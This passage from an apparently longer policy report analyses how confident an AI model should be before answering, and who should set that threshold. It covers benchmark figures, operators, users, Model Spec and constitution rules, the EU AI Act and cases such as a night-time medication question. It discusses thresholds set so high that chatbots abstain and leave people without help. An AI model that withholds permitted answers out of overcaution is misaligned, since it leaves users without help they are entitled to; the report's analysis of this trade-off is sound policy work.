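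When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. GPT-5 got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means that it got about 49% wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then. The leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, showed these leaders at the start of November 2026:

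- Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

These figures are enough to work out how often the first two models were right and wrong, and to score them at other penalties. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

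| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 56 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 57 | 46 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are about equally useful when λ is near 0.5. Someone who wants film titles may prefer Fable, which gets more answers right, but Carbon is the better choice for anyone who would rely on unchecked answers at λ = 9. Fable's hallucination rate works out at about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon's score ranked third at best, so it can't have got more than about 49% of answers right, and its very low hallucination rate came with many unanswered questions.

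Developers may also tune their models for the company's broader Intelligence Index. Raschka reports that its latest version gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. If a model has accuracy A and hallucination rate H, it gains from one more answer when the chance of being right is above

t = 1/(3 − 2A − H)

The threshold is about 0.59 for a model with 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate. It depends on how the model does on other questions because each right answer shrinks the group used to calculate the hallucination rate, which makes each wrong answer count for more.

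Artificial Analysis runs a 120-task version of Harvey's legal benchmark. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest is. Submitting nothing also gets no credit, so the implied confidence threshold for attempting a task is 0.

### Hedged answers

A hedged answer, such as "I think it was this film, but I'm only about 40% sure", gives users both an answer and a reason to be careful, so they can apply their own thresholds. They can't do this if the model leaves out the uncertainty or withholds the answer. The table shows the expected score for two users when the chance of being right is 40%.

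| User's penalty λ | Plain answer, believed | Abstention | Hedged answer, used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The hedge matches the better choice for each user only if the λ = 9 user ignores the answer. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of user, the hedge scores lower on average than abstaining when more than 2% of the λ = 9 users act on the answer. The simulation of nurses described earlier predicted that people's reliance on AI would barely change with its accuracy. It didn't include hedged answers, but it gives some reason to doubt that people will adjust their reliance this carefully.

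A phrase like "it might be" could mean 20% or 70% confidence, so a user can't compare it with a threshold. A percentage is clearer, but it is useful only if the model's confidence is well calibrated.

AA-Omniscience treats a hedged guess as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know. In one example from its grading instructions, the question is who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply counts as "not attempted" and scores 0. Someone who half remembered the name might have found the reply very helpful.

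### One question in four settings

Suppose someone asks, "What was the case where the lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up?" The model's best answer is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. Charlotin's database now lists many similar cases, so suppose the model is only 40% confident that the user means this one. The penalties and checks below are the same invented ones as before.

| Who is asking | What happens next | Threshold | Reply at 40% confidence |
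|---|---|---|---|
| Someone telling friends the story | λ = 0.5, no check | 0.33 | Give the name |
| A lawyer collecting cases to read | The right case is worth 10 points, reading it costs 0.3 | 0.03 | List it as a possibility |
| A lawyer who wants one case to cite, and will read it first | λ = 20, reading catches 90% of errors | 0.77 | Don't present it as the answer |
| A self-represented person who will paste it into a filing | λ = 20, no check | 0.95 | Don't present it as the answer |

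The same lawyer could ask for a list of cases to read and, that same afternoon, for a brief to file without checking the citations. If the model isn't sure of a case, the tool should include it in the list but not cite it as authority in the brief. Asking which court or year the user has in mind might raise the model's confidence to 90%, which would be enough if the lawyer will read the case before citing it, but still not if the lawyer will file it unread.

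## Whether developers, operators or users should set the threshold

The lawyer in the last example needs different thresholds for a reading list and a brief, and only the lawyer knows which of the two an answer is for. The developer knows more about how often the model is wrong, and the operator may have to pay if a wrong answer causes damage. When they disagree about the threshold, someone has to make the final decision.

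Knowing the model well gives someone a claim to set the abstention threshold, but so does bearing the consequences of its errors. The people who bear them often know the least about the model. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon recommends, even though the surgeon knows more about it.

### Developers

The case for the developer runs as follows:

1. Most people never change a setting, so the default decides what most of them get.
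2. The developer has tested the model on more questions than anyone else has, so it knows best how confidence relates to accuracy.
3. The people who never change a setting include some whom a wrong answer would hurt badly.
4. The developer should therefore choose a threshold that protects them.

One obvious objection to developers setting the threshold is that they don't know the stakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that the ideal penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. In a talk on their work, Santosh Vempala said that the penalty could be "as negative as you want" and that the target confidence could change with the context. A developer that sells one model to hospitals and quiz apps can't know the right penalty or target confidence for a given question.

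Those who want developers to set the threshold can reply that a default only has to be better than other defaults. Suppose that half the users in the 100-question example have an error penalty of λ = 1 and half have λ = 9. If nobody changes the setting, a default of t = 0.9 gives an average score of 14, and a default of 0.5 gives −20. If one user in ten switches to the threshold that suits them best, the averages become 15.1 and −15.5. In this example, the choice of default affects the average score far more than the freedom to change it does.

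The reply justifies setting a default threshold but not locking it, since a lock would remove even the small gain from letting people change the setting. To justify a lock, the developer would also have to argue that people who change the setting will mostly choose badly.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because a developer's tests show how confidence relates to accuracy only on the developer's questions. Moon's thresholds failed badly on questions from a different trivia set.

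### Operators

An operator knows what its product is for, and often what its users do after an abstention. It can also collect labelled questions from those users. If the right threshold depends on the product and its users, the operator has the best information for setting it. The operator may also be liable for harmful answers, which would give it a reason to set the threshold carefully.

Breast screening offers a precedent. Software that looks for cancer in mammograms scores each one and flags a woman for further tests if the score is above a threshold, called the operating point. Some makers of computer-aided detection software let clinics choose between several operating points. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial tool on three years of records from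 a regional British programme.

At its preset threshold, the tool would have recalled 48% of the women. With a threshold fitted to local records, it would have recalled 13%, well above the programme's actual rate of 5%. A software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the tool's recall rate, so the tool needed a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, it would have flagged 91% of the cancers that the programme had found. The study used old records, so it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the tool.

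The maker's default failed at a new site, and local data mostly repaired it. This supports letting operators measure performance locally, but not necessarily letting them decide how many false alarms are acceptable. The evidence on letting them decide is less reassuring. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom*, found that American radiologists recalled about twice as many women as British ones but detected cancer at a similar rate. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the gap, though British programmes also differ in other ways, such as having two people read many of the images.

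An operator's interests can pull the threshold in either direction. Suppose the operator receives a share b of the benefit of each right answer and bears a share s of the harm from each wrong one. Showing an answer with probability p of being right pays the operator if pb is greater than (1 − p)sλ, so its preferred threshold is

t = sλ/(b + sλ)

This equals the user's threshold, λ/(1 + λ), only if s and b are equal. The table shows three operators whose users all have λ = 9. The scores come from the 100-question example.

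| Operator | Share of benefit b | Share of harm s | Preferred threshold | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares both equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Profits from answers and rarely pays for errors | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | −20 |
| Pays for errors and gains little from answers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

A company that sells subscriptions may resemble the operator in the middle row. A hospital may resemble the operator in the bottom row, because a patient can sue over a wrong answer but doesn't pay the hospital when an answer saves them a trip. Stricter liability would therefore improve the subscription company's threshold but make the hospital's worse.

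Competition could correct some of this. OpenAI (2025) gives operators broad latitude in the October edition of its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave. It trusts that operators who put overly restrictive rules on end users will be "less competitive in an open market".

Competition could plausibly correct a threshold that is too high, because users notice when a product won't answer. It does much less about a threshold that is too low, and may even reward one, because users can't always tell when an answer is wrong. An operator that publishes its coverage and selective error rate lets customers compare both faults.

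### End users

The end user's case rests on different facts:

1. The cost of an error varies between questions from the same person, and that person usually knows it best.
2. The user also knows whether anyone will check the answer.
3. An adult may take risks that fall only on that adult.
4. The user should therefore decide how sure the model has to be.

One objection to letting users set the threshold is that people misread percentages. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% chance of rain tomorrow"*, asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with that forecast. Many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. Users may similarly mistake a setting marked "85% confidence" for the average accuracy of the answers, when it is the minimum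 confidence required for each one.

An operator can label a threshold setting with its results so that no one has to interpret a probability. In the 100-question example, the label for t = 0.75 would be "43 right, 7 wrong and 50 unanswered". The operator needs questions with known answers to produce this label and has to update it when the model changes.

Another objection is harder to design away. Users may prefer a confident answer to an honest abstention, and lower the threshold when they shouldn't. Take the default of 0.9 again, with half the users at λ = 1 and half at λ = 9. A λ = 1 user who lowers the threshold to 0.5 gains 22 points per 100 questions, but a λ = 9 user who does so loses 90. If a share a of the λ = 1 users and a share m of the λ = 9 users lower it, the average score is

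14 + 11a − 45m

Letting users choose the threshold therefore helps only if the λ = 1 users lower it about four times as often as the λ = 9 users do. None of the studies cited here has measured that ratio in a real product.

One argument for letting users set the threshold is that people are entitled to make their own mistakes. This is a good argument when an adult loses a bet, but it fails when a parent's mistake harms a child or a lawyer's mistake harms a client. It also assumes that users know they are taking a risk, which is doubtful if the setting is called something like "fewer interruptions".

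### A default, a range and a choice

In a mixed scheme, the developer supplies a default threshold, the operator sets a range, and each user can choose a threshold within that range. The operator's minimum, or floor, reduces the damage from bad choices. With a floor of 0.75, a user with λ = 1 who lowers the threshold gains 18 points instead of 22, but a user with λ = 9 who does so loses 30 instead of 90. The average score becomes 14 + 9a − 15m.

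| Who lowers the threshold | No choice | Free to choose 0.5 | Floor at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of λ = 1 users, no λ = 9 users | 14 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
| 60% of λ = 1 users, 20% of λ = 9 users | 14 | 11.6 | 16.4 |
| 20% of both | 14 | 7.2 | 12.8 |

When people choose well, the floor reduces the benefit of letting them choose only slightly. In the middle row, it turns the freedom to choose from a loss into a gain. In the bottom row, where people choose no better than at random, the operator should set the threshold. An operator that can survey its users about what they do with the answers can estimate which row applies.

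No later setting can restore answers that the model withholds. A developer that wants a cautious default should therefore keep the threshold in the weights low, and either set the default in software or train the model to follow a stated threshold.

The scheme should usually make it easier to raise the threshold than to lower it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, calls for more caution with instructions that unlock non-default behaviour than with instructions to be more conservative. For example, a message that claims to come from the operator deserves less suspicion if it asks Claude to be more careful.

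But Anthropic warns that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. An operator that raises the threshold on a medical product to 0.99 can leave people without help, so the range operators can choose from sometimes needs a maximum as well as a minimum.

### Floors and users who insist

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but it favours clear rules when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. These conditions also suggest when to set a minimum threshold. A question about a film title meets none of them, while a question about a toddler's medicine dose meets all three, because the harm could be severe, most parents can't judge the answer, and a frightened parent may say anything to get one.

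Users can try to get around even a justified minimum threshold by typing "just give me your best guess". If the model applies the threshold itself, this request may change its decision. Software outside the model can ignore the request, but the user can reword the question and try again. If each rewording has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer past the threshold, and the attempts are independent, ten rewordings have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The software can reduce this risk by recognising repeated questions and keeping the lowest confidence score, but the user can still switch to a different chatbot.

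A labelled guess may then be a better response than another abstention. Suppose a plain right answer earns 1 point and a hedged one 0.8, because the user has to spend time confirming it. A plain wrong answer loses 9 points and a hedged one only 1.2, because most users check before acting. A hedged answer is then worth 0.8p − 1.2(1 − p) points on average, which gives two thresholds:

- Below 0.6, abstain.
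- Between 0.6 and 0.975, give the answer with a hedge.
- Above 0.975, give the answer plainly.

Without hedging, the same user's threshold would be 0.9. Hedging makes answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 worth giving and adds a warning to those between 0.9 and 0.975. If users ignore the hedge, a hedged wrong answer loses 9 points like any other wrong answer, and the lower threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.92.

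An operator can set a minimum confidence for plain statements and a lower one for answers labelled as guesses. The minimum for plain statements can hold however much the user insists, because it only limits how the model presents an answer. A minimum for guesses requires the model to withhold the answer, so it is harder to enforce. It is also harder to justify, unless the answer could hurt someone other than the user.

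### What OpenAI and Anthropic let people change

OpenAI describes its approach as a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the advice on expressing uncertainty is a default that OpenAI classes as a guideline, which means operators (whom OpenAI calls developers) and users can override it implicitly. For instance, a request to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The instruction to avoid factual errors is one level higher, so overriding it takes an explicit request.

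The section on uncertainty contains no numerical threshold. Instead, OpenAI ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

This ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1, because it doesn't specify how much worse a confident wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI does say that the decision to answer should depend on how uncertain the model is and how much a wrong answer could harm the user.

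OpenAI's examples, which are more specific than the ranking, imply a higher threshold for identifying a pill than for solving a hard mathematics problem, as Chow's rule would. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medication. Guessing that it is ibuprofen is a violation, and so is replying only "I can't answer that." On a hard competition problem, "This question is too hard for me" is also a violation, but a flawed solution in which the model admits a doubtful assumption has only "minor issues".

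By default, OpenAI's models express doubt in phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless a user or operator asks for them. This suits ordinary conversation, but anyone who wants to apply their own threshold has to know to ask for a number.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, so details of the October edition may have changed. The Model Spec describes a goal rather than measured behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it "a north star" for OpenAI's continuing work on its models.

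Anthropic's current constitution, from January 2026, replaced a 2023 list of principles (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic uses "operator" and "user" much as this report does, and describes a "layered system" very close to the mixed scheme. Operators can change or restrict Claude's defaults within Anthropic's bounds. They can also prevent users from making changes, or allow changes up to the operator's own level of permission.

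Anthropic's honesty norms don't include a numerical threshold either. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, so a user who says "stop hedging" can change Claude's answers less than OpenAI's October guideline would allow. Claude can still leave out needless caveats, or give a guess that both it and the user understand to be a guess.

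The companies also differ over how far operators can use "I don't know" to withhold information. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to say it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4, and the model complies. Anthropic lets operators keep the underlying model secret, but Claude should never directly deny being Claude. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. If users can't tell whether a model lacks an answer or has been told to withhold it, an abstention is less helpful to them in deciding where to look next.

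### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, and later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider, and the organisation that uses it a deployer. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot is a deployer, while the company that built the chatbot on someone else's model is normally the provider.

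Articles 13 to 15 and 26 divide the work in a similar way to the mixed scheme, though they don't mention an abstention threshold. Article 15 requires the provider to state an accuracy level, as mentioned earlier. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight and monitor the system.

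These duties might not cover the threshold. A declared accuracy figure means little without coverage, which these articles don't explicitly require. At t = 0.9, the model in the 100-question example could have a declared accuracy of 95% while leaving 80 questions unanswered. If the deployer then lowered t to 0.5, accuracy would fall to 79% and the declared figure would be wrong.

A provider could solve this by declaring accuracy and coverage at several thresholds and stating in the instructions which thresholds a deployer may use. Because deployers have a duty to follow the instructions, the permitted range would be legally binding. A deployer that sets a threshold outside that range might legally become the provider if the change counts as a substantial modification.

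Article 14 is also better suited to errors than to abstentions. A nurse can override a wrong answer on the screen, but an abstention doesn't show what the software held back. An operator could let staff see withheld drafts, clearly marked, while patients see only the abstention.

### One threshold and unequal coverage

A single threshold applies the same rule to every answer but affects groups of users differently. Suppose English speakers ask the 100 questions in the example, and speakers of a language the model performs less well in ask the same questions. Suppose also that the model's confidence for the second group is 80% on 20 questions, 60% on 30 and 30% on 50, and that these figures are accurate too.

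| Group | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 0.75 | 43 | 7 | 50 | 22 |
| Second group | 0.75 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| Second group | 0.5 | 34 | 16 | 50 | −14 |

With the same threshold, the second group gets answers to 20 questions instead of 50. Lowering its threshold to 0.5 makes coverage equal but leaves those users worse off, because they get four times as many wrong answers. Better training data, documents in the second language or a human interpreter would help them more.

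The conclusion changes if the second group cannot get help elsewhere, for example because no local doctor or lawyer speaks their language. Suppose each abstention therefore subtracts 1 point from the group's score. The best threshold for them is then 0.5, and lowering the threshold to that level raises their score from −76 to −64. They are still far worse off than the English speakers, but the lower threshold no longer adds to the disadvantage.

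Confidence scores are often less accurate for such groups, which makes the problem worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy but could widen the gap between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that abstention methods developed for English performed up to 20.5% worse in languages with little training data.

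Individual users can't see how coverage and accuracy differ between languages, because each user sees only their own abstentions. An operator can measure both if it collects labelled questions in each language. This is a good reason not to leave the threshold entirely to users, and for developers to publish results by language along with their default thresholds.

### A patient at night

Suppose a patient just home from hospital wakes at two in the morning, realises they missed a dose of a blood thinner, and asks the hospital's chatbot whether to take it now. The developer doesn't know whether the hospital has a nurse on call, and the answer can change the threshold a great deal. In the earlier example of the toddler's medicine, having nobody to ask until morning lowered the threshold from 0.98 to 0.80.

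A hospital that deploys a chatbot knows its night staffing, so it should set the abstention threshold and use a different one when the nurse goes home. Its choice still needs oversight, because fear of lawsuits may lead it to set the chatbot to abstain too often. A patient who takes a wrong dose may sue, but one who gets no answer and has a stroke may never trace it to the chatbot. The hospital can find out whether abstentions harm patients by following up a sample of them as well as a sample of errors.

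The patient should be able to ask for more caution but not less, at least for plain statements about the dose. Patients are entitled to take risks with their own health, but this one can't check the answer and may not be thinking clearly.

Some of the reply shouldn't depend on the threshold. Anthropic asks Claude to give basic safety information or point to emergency services whenever someone's life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. Here, Claude would list the signs of a clot or a serious bleed and say when to call an ambulance.

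### A lawyer who wants speculative leads

The lawyer's request is the best case for letting the user set the threshold. A lawyer who asks for long shots knows that most of them will fail and intends to read through them, which is why a threshold of about 0.03 was justified earlier. If the developer had trained the model to answer only above 0.9, the model could not fulfill the request. An operator that fixed one threshold for its whole product would have to set it either too high for the lists of long shots to be useful or too low for briefs to be safe.

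Anthropic doesn't count brainstorming as sincere assertion, so Claude can suggest a legal case without claiming that it applies. Under the October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, asking for speculative leads would probably count as implied permission to be less cautious. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that help courts research and interpret the law, but not a private lawyer's research tool.

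A minimum threshold is still useful when the answer will reach clients or courts, who didn't choose a threshold of 0.03. Lawyers also have a duty to verify what they file. The operator can let users choose any threshold for a list of leads but require at least 0.95 for an unchecked statement in a draft filing. It should also keep the label "unverified" attached when someone copies a case from the list into the draft. A careless lawyer can still delete the label, but keeping it attached by default makes an honest mistake less likely.

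### A student who turns caution off

A student finds the abstentions annoying and turns them off permanently. This is a reasonable choice for homework. With λ = 1, answering everything in the 100-question example scores 28, compared with 18 at the default threshold of t = 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would score 40, so the student would have done better to lower the threshold than to turn abstention off.

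But the same student may also ask dangerous questions, such as how many painkillers are safe to take or which cleaning products are safe to mix. If a wrong answer to one of these loses 49 points, answering everything scores −1,700 per 100 questions, compared with −30 at the default. Turning caution off gains a tenth of a point on each homework question and loses 16.7 points on each dangerous one, so it is a mistake if more than about one question in 170 is dangerous.

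The student chose the setting while thinking about homework, so it shouldn't carry over to medicine. An operator can limit the setting to one conversation or subject and keep a minimum threshold for questions about health and physical safety. If the student insists on a guess about the homework, the model can give one and label it as a guess. The operator should still enforce the minimum for the question about painkillers, and have the model suggest checking the packet, asking a pharmacist or calling a poison line.

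The case for developers limiting how far users can adjust the threshold is stronger when the users are young. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because their needs differ from those of adults. Those principles concern age-appropriate behaviour in general, but a developer could apply the same idea to the threshold and give younger users a narrower range.

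A school that provides a chatbot has an interest in its abstention threshold, because students have trouble noticing a wrong answer in a subject they are still learning and may remember it for years. The school might reasonably set a minimum threshold for homework, or have the model offer a first step when its confidence in the solution is low.
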